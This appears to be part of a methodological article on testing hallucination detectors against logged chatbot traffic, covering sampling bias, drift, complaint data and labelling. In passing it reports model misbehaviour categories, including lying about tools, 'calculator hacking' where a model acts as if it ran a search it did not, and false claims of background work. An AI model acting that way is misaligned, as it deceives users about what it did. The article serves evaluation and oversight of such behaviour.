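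**Redacted names.** Privacy software especially harms tests of entity probes because it removes what the probes score. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used automatic tools to strip names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses from text in ten or more languages. Such tools can't reliably tell a private person from a book's author. If an answer credits a book to the wrong author or invents a web address, redaction can delete the error and make the answer look sound. The removal is also uneven. Stories that Gupta and colleagues reproduce from the released data still contain their characters' full names. Placeholders also change the text the model reads when an evaluator recomputes the activations. The cleanest solution is to label the answers and compute the detector's scores inside the operator's secure systems before redaction.

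**Blocked answers.** Some services check each answer before the user sees it and replace those that fail. If the log stores only the replacement, the original is lost. The bias is worst when the check is itself a hallucination detector. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, if the service blocks everything the detector flags, 87,000 original answers remain, of which 1,500 are hallucinated. The apparent base rate falls from 5% to 1.7%. The same detector at the same threshold would have a recall of zero on this log, because every remaining hallucination is one it missed. A new detector would look worse than it is if it tends to miss the same answers. To avoid this, the operator needs to store the original answer alongside the replacement.

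The evaluator also has to decide whether to measure what the model wrote or what users saw. The pre-release forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover the model alone. OpenAI expected lower rates in live use because other safeguards would catch some violations. For harassment, the forecast implies about 47 violating answers per 100,000, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000 in live traffic. If both figures came from the same grader, other errors in the forecast were larger than any reduction from the safeguards.

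### Public substitutes for a private log

Researchers outside AI companies mostly rely on two collections from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then separately confirm that the researchers could publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models, singly or side by side. Users consented by accepting the terms of use.

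| | WildChat (first full release) | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; Vicuna-13B about 49% |
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% |
| Average answer, in tokens | 441 | 215 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M has an advantage for testing probes because it includes answers from Vicuna, an open model whose activations anyone can recompute for those answers. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has kept private, so a tester has to read another model's activations or generate new answers.

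Its users are less typical, though. Zheng and colleagues describe most of them as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Some groups of prompts follow the same template so closely that scripts probably submitted them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts. People trying to trip up a model may raise the hallucination rate by asking trick questions that provoke false answers, or lower it by sending riddles and insults that contain nothing to check. The release flags conversations with redacted personal details, so an evaluator can check whether they give different results.

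Zhao and colleagues expect that many WildChat users worked in computing, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic classifiers marked 10.5% of user messages as toxic. In a sample of 1,000 conversations sorted by the user's first request, 62% concerned creative writing or help with writing, and only 6.3% asked for factual information. A random draw of 1,000 English conversations would therefore yield about 60 factual questions, which is very few for measuring recall. Responses to other requests can contain factual errors too, but checking them would involve reading many stories.

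*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how unusual WildChat's users are. It compares a later, larger version of WildChat with the logs of 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped Copilot users by how many days they were active and sampled at random within each group, so that light and heavy users both appeared in large numbers. They used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose and subject.

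WildChat resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones, but it differed considerably from both. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subjects, WildChat's divergence was 0.19 from the heavy users and 0.28 from the light ones. For purposes, it was 0.26 and 0.34. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's light users, compared with 6.4% among Copilot's heavy users and 3.5% among its light users. For programming, the shares were 14.5%, 8.9% and 5.1%, in the same order. WildChat had fewer conversations about travel and shopping than Copilot.

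*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. This need not contradict what Gupta and colleagues found, because someone who uses chatbots every day may visit this particular website once. Both studies also identify users by IP address, and one person can have several. Together, the findings suggest that WildChat contains many single visits by experienced users, along with the few very active people in Gupta and colleagues' study. Limiting each user to one conversation would reduce the influence of the very active people but not that of the experienced users who visited once.

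Consent may also change what people type. *Bowling with ChatGPT* points out that WildChat's users knew in advance that others would read their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study based on WildChat, adds that the models on offer and the collection period may have shaped the patterns it found. A test on WildChat is still closer to ordinary use than a test on trivia questions, but its error rates apply only to WildChat.

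### How traffic changes over time

Even a complete log covers only past traffic, which may differ from current traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Copilot for six months in 2024 and found that simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations in the first ten days to 49% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 13% to 19%, and text generation from 6% to 12%. For a hallucination detector, this means fewer one-line answers and more long ones, with more entities in each.

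Individual users barely changed their habits. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. An evaluator who keeps testing on the same customers could therefore miss most of the change, which a fresh sample of all current traffic would show.

Traffic can also change abruptly. After September 2024, the daily number of WildChat conversations spiked because one or more people used the free service to process large batches of text. Many prompts followed identical templates for tasks such as translation or picking out names. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at that point. An operator with a similar spike shouldn't automatically do the same, because if the batch customer is still there next month, that traffic belongs in the target.

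### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old prompts

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether past traffic predicts later traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how a new model would behave, they:

1. drew user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, and kept each conversation up to that message;
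2. had the new model write the next answer;
3. had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judge whether the answer belonged to any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing the results of a web search;
4. used the share of answers in each category as the forecast, and after release compared it with the share in the new model's live traffic.

They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

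They compared the method with two simpler ones. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic, so a test set can come straight from a log and still be unrepresentative.

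Williams and colleagues compared the new method with the challenging prompts on categories of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The new method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The sample is small, even with all three launches combined. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because the extremism prompts never produced a violation in any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the new method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16 of 27.

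Assuming no change was a much harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most for a launch decision, but nobody knows which they are until after the launch. An operator whose model and users change little from month to month may get equally accurate estimates by reusing last month's rate.

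Most forecasts were reasonably close to the live rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a live rate between 7 and 15. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The live rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast.

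### Changed prompts and unfaithful reruns

A forecast can fail because users send different prompts after the launch, or because the rerun doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live system. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers to prompts from its own deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ live rate = (forecast ÷ rerun on new prompts) × (rerun on new prompts ÷ live rate)

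The first factor reflects only the change in prompts, because both of its parts use the same model and the same rerun software. The second reflects the rerun, because both of its parts use prompts from the same deployment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the reruns. With perfectly faithful reruns, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the rerun accounts for at least a factor of 8 of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their rerun software differed from the live system, and they have since changed that software. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search made today won't return what it returned in January.

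The reruns had looked realistic by another measure. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the reruns as tests, compared with 5.4% of the live conversations and nearly all conventional test items. Conversations can evidently look real and still give the wrong rate for a particular behaviour.

An evaluator can avoid much of this error if the model that wrote the logged answers is still available. The evaluator can then replay the answers, running the stored text through the model to recompute its activations without generating new text. This tests the probe on hallucinations that really occurred, with only small numerical differences in the activations. An evaluator testing a probe on an unreleased model cannot do this and faces both kinds of error.

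The result on changed prompts is reassuring, but it covers a short interval and a single product. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations ran from March 12 to March 26. Williams and colleagues caution that the findings don't show what would happen after a major change in what the model can do, and OpenAI adds that world events and seasons could also shift the traffic. A school holiday, for instance, would probably remove many homework questions.

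Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of a single deployment than from one model to the next. Only in the categories that changed most was the difference between models larger. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt during a deployment rather than from changes in traffic. Either way, a sample from a single week can mislead. Williams and colleagues had drawn prompts from a long period to smooth out this variation, but later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. An evaluator can draw from several recent weeks and report each week separately, which at least shows how much the rate varies.

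### How WildChat compares as a source of prompts

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations, for which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote new final answers. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat, they also picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than one might expect from prompts that are two to three years old and come from a self-selected group of users.

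WildChat did worst on the categories closest to hallucination, which the average hides. The companion article *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) identifies six categories as most relevant to agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps). These include invented facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims about tools. Errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, so a few extreme cases probably dominate it. WildChat's conversations rarely involve tools and are short. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

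### Whether the study measured hallucination

None of the 20 categories covers hallucination as such. The three nearest ones appear below, with rates per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4.

| Category | What counts | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | Presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't | 127 | 268 | 322 |
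| Conceals Uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 339 | 244 | 247 |
| Lying About Tools | Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 198 | 65 | 207 |

Despite its name, the first category is closer to lying than to ordinary error. It doesn't include an answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty if nothing in the model's reasoning suggests doubt. Lying About Tools comes closest to the definition of hallucination used for supplied sources, because the answer contradicts or goes beyond what the tool returned. A few other categories cover false statements about the model's own actions, such as claims to be working in the background. The rates in the table, between 0.2% and 0.3% of answers, therefore can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinates.

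The table shows that past traffic predicts some behaviours better than others, even when they are closely related. For false claims about tools, the forecast was almost exact, while the previous model's rate was too low by a factor of three. For the other two categories, the previous model's rate was more accurate than the forecast.

### Why a stable rate does not guarantee a stable detector

The OpenAI study measured how often models misbehave but did not test whether a detector works equally well on old and new traffic. A detector's recall can change while the hallucination rate stays the same. Suppose a probe catches 80% of wrong dates but only 40% of misread documents. If hallucinations divide evenly between the two, its recall is 60%. If a new upload feature raises misread documents to 80% of hallucinations without changing the overall number, recall drops to 48%, and a forecast of the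 hallucination rate would not show the drop.

An operator can track the share of answers the detector flags each week without labelling any of them. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π, the flagged share is rπ + f(1 − π). For the detector in the earlier example it is 13%, and it would rise to 14.8% if the base rate went from 5% to 8%. A jump shows that something has changed, but the same rise could come from more false alarms, and a drop in recall can cancel out a rise in the base rate. In the upload example, recall falls from 60% to 48% at a 5% base rate, which lowers the flagged share by only 0.6 percentage points and could be mistaken for ordinary weekly variation. Only newly labelled answers can show which of the three quantities has changed, so an operator who relies on a detector needs to repeat at least a small version of the test whenever the model or the product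 changes.

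## Choosing which logged answers to label

After settling which traffic the log represents, the evaluator has to choose which answers to check. In the earlier example, 5% of the 100,000 answers contain a hallucination. If the budget covers 2,000 answers, a random sample would contain about 100 hallucinated answers and 1,900 sound ones, so the evaluator would spend most of the effort confirming sound answers. Checking answers that a detector flagged or a user complained about finds far more hallucinations on the same budget, but it can also make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

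| Route | What decides which answers enter | What it finds cheaply | Distortion if the evaluator simply counts the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | Chance | The base rate and the common errors | None beyond luck |
| Stratified draw (by topic, length or language) | Chance, within groups the evaluator sets | Errors in small or risky groups | Recall, false positive rate and AUROC shift towards the groups drawn more heavily |
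| Flags from the detector under test | The detector's own score | Its false alarms and the hallucinations it already catches | Recall and false positive rate too high, AUROC usually too low |
| Flags from another tool, or an uncertainty score | The other tool's score | Hallucinations of the kinds that tool can find | Recall and false positive rate too high if the tools tend to agree, too low if they tend to disagree; AUROC can move either way |
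| User complaints | Users | Errors that people noticed and minded | Direction unknown for all three |

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, so oversampling hallucinations does not bias it as long as flagged and unflagged hallucinations have the same inclusion probability. This is the chance that the procedure selects a given answer. Likewise, the false positive rate is unbiased if flagged and unflagged sound answers have the same inclusion probability. Each estimate is biased when the two probabilities it depends on differ. Oversampling hallucinations also inflates precision and the apparent base rate, even when recall and the false positive rate are unbiased.

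### Random and stratified draws

In a uniform random draw, every answer is equally likely to be selected. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI made exclusions much like those of Williams and colleagues, then sampled uniformly from the remaining ChatGPT conversations with the previous model.

A uniform random sample has no selection bias relative to the remaining traffic, but its estimates still vary by chance. With 100 hallucinated answers, it measures recall rather poorly. If the true recall is 70%, the measured recall would fall between about 61% and 79% in 19 out of 20 draws. The sample measures the false positive rate well because it contains 1,900 sound answers, and the measured rate would usually fall between 9% and 11%.

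The number of errors in a uniform random sample depends on the base rate. OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 launch, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows at least one major factual error in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and 22.0% from the older o3. A random sample of 2,000 answers would therefore contain about 96 with such errors for GPT-5 and 440 for o3. A sample of this size is too small for rare behaviour. OpenAI expected about 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so 2,000 random answers would most likely contain none.

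A stratified draw divides the log into groups and samples at random within each. If 2% of the traffic is in Swahili, a uniform draw of 2,000 answers contains about 40 in Swahili, of which perhaps two are hallucinated. An evaluator who needs to know whether the detector works in Swahili can draw 500 Swahili answers instead.

However, a sample chosen this way no longer has the log's proportions. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 answers are long. Of these, 15% contain a hallucination, and the detector catches 60% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. Of the 80,000 short answers, 2.5% contain a hallucination, and the detector catches 85% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags about 8% of the sound ones. Across the whole log, this gives the same 5% base rate, 70% recall and 10% false positive rate as before.

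An evaluator who labels 1,000 long and 1,000 short answers finds about 175 hallucinations instead of 100. But if they pool the two groups, recall appears to be 64% and the false positive rate 13%. These figures are biased because long answers make up half the sample but only a fifth of the traffic. The evaluator can avoid this bias by reporting the groups separately, or correct the pooled figures by weighting each answer by the inverse of its inclusion probability (20 for a long answer, 80 for a short one).

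The groups don't have to be accurate for the weighting to work. If a topic classifier files a tax question under "law", the question still has a known chance of selection. A bad classifier only makes the stratification less useful.

### Labelling the answers a detector flagged

Operators often already have labels for flagged answers, because staff review them as part of their daily work. Reusing those labels requires no extra labeling, but if the sample contains only flagged answers, measured recall will be 100%, because the sample excludes every hallucination the detector missed. The measured false positive rate will also be 100%, because every sound answer in the sample is a false alarm.

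Adding some unflagged answers isn't enough to fix this. The table shows what happens if the evaluator labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers and counts them as one sample.

| | Whole log | 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 2,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged | 3,500 | 269 | 538 |
| Hallucinated, not flagged | 1,500 | 17 | 0 |
| Sound, flagged | 9,500 | 731 | 1,462 |
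| Sound, not flagged | 85,500 | 983 | 0 |
| Recall | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 43% | 100% |
| Precision | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The detector flagged 13,000 answers and left 87,000 alone. A flagged answer therefore had a 1 in 13 chance of selection and an unflagged one a 1 in 87 chance. Writing k for the ratio of these chances, here 6.7, and r for the true recall,

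apparent recall = kr / (kr + 1 − r).

With r = 0.70, this gives 94%. Replacing r with the actual false positive rate of 10% gives 43%. When k is 1, both are correct. Precision is correct in every column because the evaluator sampled the flagged answers at random.

The AUROC row is calculated by assuming that the scores of hallucinated and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, which fits the example's other figures. Most sound answers in the log have low scores, so a typical hallucination easily outranks them. AUROC falls in the sample of flagged answers because the only sound answers left are those with high scores, which are harder to rank below hallucinations.

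Drawing 1,000 answers from each side is a good design if the evaluator records the chance of selection on each side and weights the labels accordingly. Treating the result as a simple random sample is a mistake.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only if the test result exceeds some threshold, so researchers learn little about cancer in men below it. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. According to the same paper, a simulation study, such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, meaning cases that the test missed. The example has this problem too, because everything the evaluator learns about missed hallucinations comes from 17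 answers.

A subtler version arises when flagged and unflagged answers get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. According to the review, giving the better check to patients with a positive result overstates both sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

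The same can happen when experts review flagged answers and a quick automatic check covers the rest. If the quick check finds only half of the 1,500 missed hallucinations in the example, it labels the other 750 as sound. Recall then appears to be 82%, even if the evaluator has labelled the entire log.

### Letting another tool choose

An evaluator can choose answers with a tool other than the detector, such as a language model that searches the web for each claim. Suppose this tool flags 3,000 of the 5,000 hallucinated answers. If the tool and the detector catch hallucinations independently of each other, the detector will have flagged 70% of those 3,000, and the recall estimate will be correct even though the sample was far from random.

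Two tools are rarely so unrelated. Both may easily catch an invented book title but often miss a wrong digit, which can make the detector's recall look too high. If it has flagged 2,600 of the 3,000, its recall appears to be 87%. Recall can also look too low. A tool that compares answers with supplied documents will select many contradictions of those documents, which a probe for errors about the world wasn't built to catch. If the probe has flagged only 1,800 of the 3,000, its recall appears to be 60%.

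Selecting answers with high uncertainty scores can leave out the errors that an activation probe is worst at detecting. Semantic entropy, for instance, is low when the model repeats the same false answer every time, so such answers never enter the sample, and the probe may miss many of them too. Labeling a few hundred low-uncertainty answers would show whether it does.

Some evaluators select the answers the detector is most uncertain about, which are those with scores near its threshold. This is sensible for training, because labels on these answers improve the probe the most, but it makes a close to useless test set. The answers all have nearly the same score, so the AUROC will be near 0.5 however good the detector is on ordinary traffic.

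### Easy and hard cases

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on which hallucinations are in the sample, because some are easier to detect than others. Suppose the detector ranks an invented book title above a random sound answer 98% of the time, but a wrong date only 70% of the time. If the log's hallucinations divide evenly between the two kinds, the AUROC is the average, 0.84. With the same detector and base rate, it would be 0.95 in a sample where nine out of ten hallucinations are invented titles, and 0.73 in one where nine out of ten are wrong dates.

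Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test that separates patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers may do much worse in a clinic, where the cancers are at an early stage and the people without cancer have other illnesses.

The choice of which sound answers to label matters just as much. Greetings, jokes and simple rewrites contain few factual claims, so a detector will probably give most of them low scores. An evaluator may drop them because there is nothing to check, but this removes the easiest sound answers, which lowers the AUROC and raises the false positive rate. Leaving them out is reasonable if the target traffic consists of factual questions, but it is a mistake if the operator plans to run the detector on everything.

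The choice of prompts can change comparisons between models in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures factual errors on three sets: conversations typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT use, conversations users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts, but only by about 30% on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol cut them by roughly 60% on all three. Someone who tested only the medical, legal and financial prompts would have thought the two models improved about equally.

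### Comparing rival detectors

Search engine researchers face a related problem because nobody can judge every document in a large collection against every query. Commonly, several search systems each submit their top results, often the first 100, and human assessors judge only the documents in this pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so a new system that finds a relevant document the pooled systems missed gets no credit for it, and the document may even count as an error.

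Labelling only the answers that one detector flagged biases the comparison in that detector's favor. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 3,500 of the 5,000 hallucinated answers, independently of each other, so both have a true recall of 70%. If the evaluator labels only the answers A flagged, the known hallucinations are the 3,500 that A caught. B caught 2,450 of these, so A's recall appears to be 100% and B's 70%. B also caught 1,050 hallucinations that A missed. These count as false alarms if the evaluator treats unlabelled answers as free of hallucinations, much as search researchers treat unjudged documents as irrelevant.

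Comparing AUROC creates the opposite bias, against A. Among the answers A flagged, A's AUROC drops to 0.75 under the earlier assumptions, while B's stays at 0.90, because the selection narrows the range of A's scores but not B's. An evaluator can therefore make either detector look better by choosing which measure to report.

Medicine has this problem when who gets the definitive check depends on the combined results of several screening tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the naive approach, which leaves out everyone without a verified diagnosis. It also describes an extension of Begg and Greenes's method to three tests.

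For hallucination detectors, the simplest remedy is to pool the answers flagged by any candidate and add a random sample of those that none flagged. The random sample also makes the set usable for future detectors, since answers that only a new detector flags would otherwise have no labels.

### Answers users complained about

Users check answers for free, with knowledge that no hired checker has. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives an example from ChatGPT's logs. A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant relied on outdated sources, named a different and weaker earthquake, and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The user knew this was wrong from having felt the earthquake, and questioned the answer several times.

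Some users complain through a thumbs-down button or an error report. Researchers also look for implicit complaints in what users type next. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to classify user replies in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations, about 9%.

Few of these are reports of hallucinations. "Factual error" is one of nine kinds of dissatisfaction on Shi and colleagues' list, which also includes complaints about style or missing detail and requests for a revision. The sorting is also rough. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on dissatisfaction with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), about the same as the agreement between human annotators.

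Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how much feedback such automatic sorting misses. They read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and labelled every user message after the first. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the messages that contained positive or negative feedback. It found 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it picked did contain feedback. These figures are doubtful because the paper reports lower accuracy for deciding whether a message contains feedback than for a three-way choice that also separates praise from criticism, even though the three-way choice should be harder.

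Much of the negative feedback wasn't about mistakes. In two of the four types Liu and colleagues identify, the user rephrases the request or asks for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis. An evaluator looking for hallucinations would still have to check every complaint.

Praise is also a poor sign that an answer is sound. In both collections, the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026), which turns WildChat replies into training data, counts some relevant follow-up questions as implicit approval. In a factual test, this could count false answers as correct, since a user who believes an invented court case may well ask more about it. *WildReward* also drops answers whose replies contain no clear signal. That may suit training a model on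 user satisfaction, but a test set built this way would lose the many answers that users simply read and accepted.

### Errors that users can't notice

A hallucination gets into a complaint sample only if the user notices it and complains. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The earthquake user had felt the ground shake, but someone who asks when a treaty took effect has no such evidence and can't tell a wrong year from the right one.

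Some errors become apparent only later in the conversation. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, ran it, and reported that all the data was gone. If the user had run it after closing the chat, the log would contain only the request and the answer. Errors are also harder to spot in short conversations, because a user who asks one question and leaves never reports a problem.

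Sheahan had reasoning models examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The reasoning models were looking for a cause of the user's displeasure, which may have inflated the figure. They also found some violations that users seemed unable to notice.

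If conversations that turn sour are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, searching only those is more efficient, but it misses most of the violations. For example, if one conversation in ten turned sour, those would account for only 18% of the conversations with violations.

The effect on a detector's measured recall depends on whether users tend to notice the same errors the detector flags. If users are twice as likely to report a flagged hallucination as an unflagged one, k in the earlier formula is 2, and a true recall of 70% appears as 82%. If they are half as likely, it appears as 54%. Either is plausible. Users and probes may both catch blatant inventions easily. But a user who has pasted in a lease can easily spot an answer that contradicts it, while a probe for errors about the world may miss it.

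The correct answers in a complaint sample are also unusual. Some contradicted a user's firm misconception, and others were written in an annoying style. A false positive rate measured on them is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic.

### What OpenAI's tests with flagged conversations measure

OpenAI now tests new models on old conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (late October 2026) still lists this test. The test measures how often a new model's answers contain any factual error and how often they repeat the error the user flagged.

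The two measures can show different amounts of improvement. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but reproduced the flagged errors significantly less often. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on factual errors and significantly better on flagged ones.

Selection may explain part of the July difference. The flagged errors are ones that earlier models made, so a model that differs from them will tend to repeat fewer, even if it makes just as many new ones. A similar bias arises when one detector chooses the pool, but here the older models are at a disadvantage. The count of all errors is the fairer measure, although it too comes from conversations in which an earlier model is known to have failed.

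OpenAI warns that error rates in a complaint sample will be much higher than in production. The sample is still useful for checking whether a detector catches errors that have already bothered people, and for finding kinds of error the evaluator hadn't thought of. It should be scored separately from the random sample, because nobody knows how likely a given user was to complain, so weighting can't correct its bias without further assumptions.

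### Users, conversations, answers and entities

An evaluator can sample users, conversations, answers or single entities, and the choice changes each answer's chance of being labeled. If the evaluator draws conversations at random and labels one random answer from each, an answer in a 200-answer conversation is 1/200 as likely to be labeled as the only answer in a conversation. If models make more errors late in long conversations, perhaps because they build on earlier mistakes, the sample will contain too few of those errors.

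Drawing answers at random from the whole log gives each answer the same chance of being labeled, but heavy users then supply much of the sample. An evaluator who wants a rate that weights all users equally can instead draw users at random and then draw one answer from each.

Labeling several answers from one conversation saves time, because the checker has to read the earlier turns only once. But those answers share a user and a topic, and often contain the same mistake, so ten of them provide less information about the detector than ten answers from different conversations.

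This problem is especially severe for entities. The long answers that Prasad and colleagues collected contain about 65 checkable entities each, so 2,000 labelled entities could come from just 31 answers. To test an entity probe, it's better to draw many more answers and check a few randomly chosen entities in each. If the test counts whole answers, though, the checker has to go through every entity, because an answer is sound only if all its entities are.

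A complaint or flag may not be attached to the answer that prompted it. A user who objects in the fifth turn may be objecting to something the model wrote in the second. The evaluator has to decide in advance which answer enters the sample, because choosing the one that looks worst would reintroduce selection bias.

### Duplicates and large accounts

If one customer's template makes up a fifth of the traffic, a random draw of 2,000 answers will contain about 400 nearly identical exchanges, and labelling all of them wastes effort. The evaluator can group them, label a few dozen at random, and weight the results by the group's size. Deleting the duplicates instead would measure the detector on distinct requests rather than on actual traffic, and its false positive rate can be very different between the two.

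A limit on answers per account keeps any one account from dominating the sample, but one operator can control many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studies operators who spread their requests over many accounts, often to train a rival model on the answers. The paper cites one provider's report that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts carried more than 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit aimed at very heavy accounts would hardly affect them. Even a draw of one answer per account could include up to 24,000 answers to the operation's requests.

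One account may also relay requests from many people. In one campaign Khilar mentions, 5,380 fraudulent accounts relayed almost 300,000 customer requests.

Providers can find some of these groups from request timing. In three hours of traffic from a production service, Khilar's method found two relays of 46 and 56 accounts with nearly identical request counts. Timing shows only that accounts share software, and a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts can produce the same pattern. The evaluator can treat such a group as one customer for sampling without deciding whether it's fraudulent. If the operator bans the fraudulent accounts, their traffic is no longer part of the target, and the evaluator should remove it from the sample.

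### Keeping training users out of the test

Some operators will have trained or adjusted the probe on answers from the same log. Removing those answers from the test isn't enough, because closely related ones may remain. A student who asked ten questions about the French Revolution last week will probably ask more this week, and a company's requests may all share one system prompt. If such exchanges are split between the training data and the test, the probe can do well by recognising the topic or the format, as Seo and colleagues' probe did before they separated the topics.

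The safest method is to assign whole users to training or testing before sampling. All employees of a business customer should go on the same side, and so should accounts that appear to belong to one operator. A search for near-identical prompts across the two sides will catch templates that unrelated users copied from the same website. The test answers should also come from a later period than the training answers, because the detector will run on future traffic.

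The same separation applies to the answers used to set the detector's threshold. If the evaluator picks the threshold that gives a 10% false positive rate on the test answers, the test can't show whether that rate will hold on new answers.

A strict split by user may slightly understate a detector's performance for a service with a stable customer base, since many production users will also be in the training data. An operator can measure the difference by testing separately on new answers to those users and on answers to users who are not in the training data. The second result shows what performance to expect as new customers arrive.

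## Labelling logged answers

Once the sample is chosen, someone has to decide which answers contain hallucinations, and any mistake in the labels affects the detector's measured error rates. When hallucinations are rare, a labeller that is right about five times in six can make a fairly good detector look almost useless.

### Checking an answer step by step

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Decide whether the answer makes any claims that someone could check.
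2. Split it into claims, or into entities if the detector scores entities.
3. Search for evidence on each one, as of the date of the answer.
4. Label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and note the page and passage behind the label.
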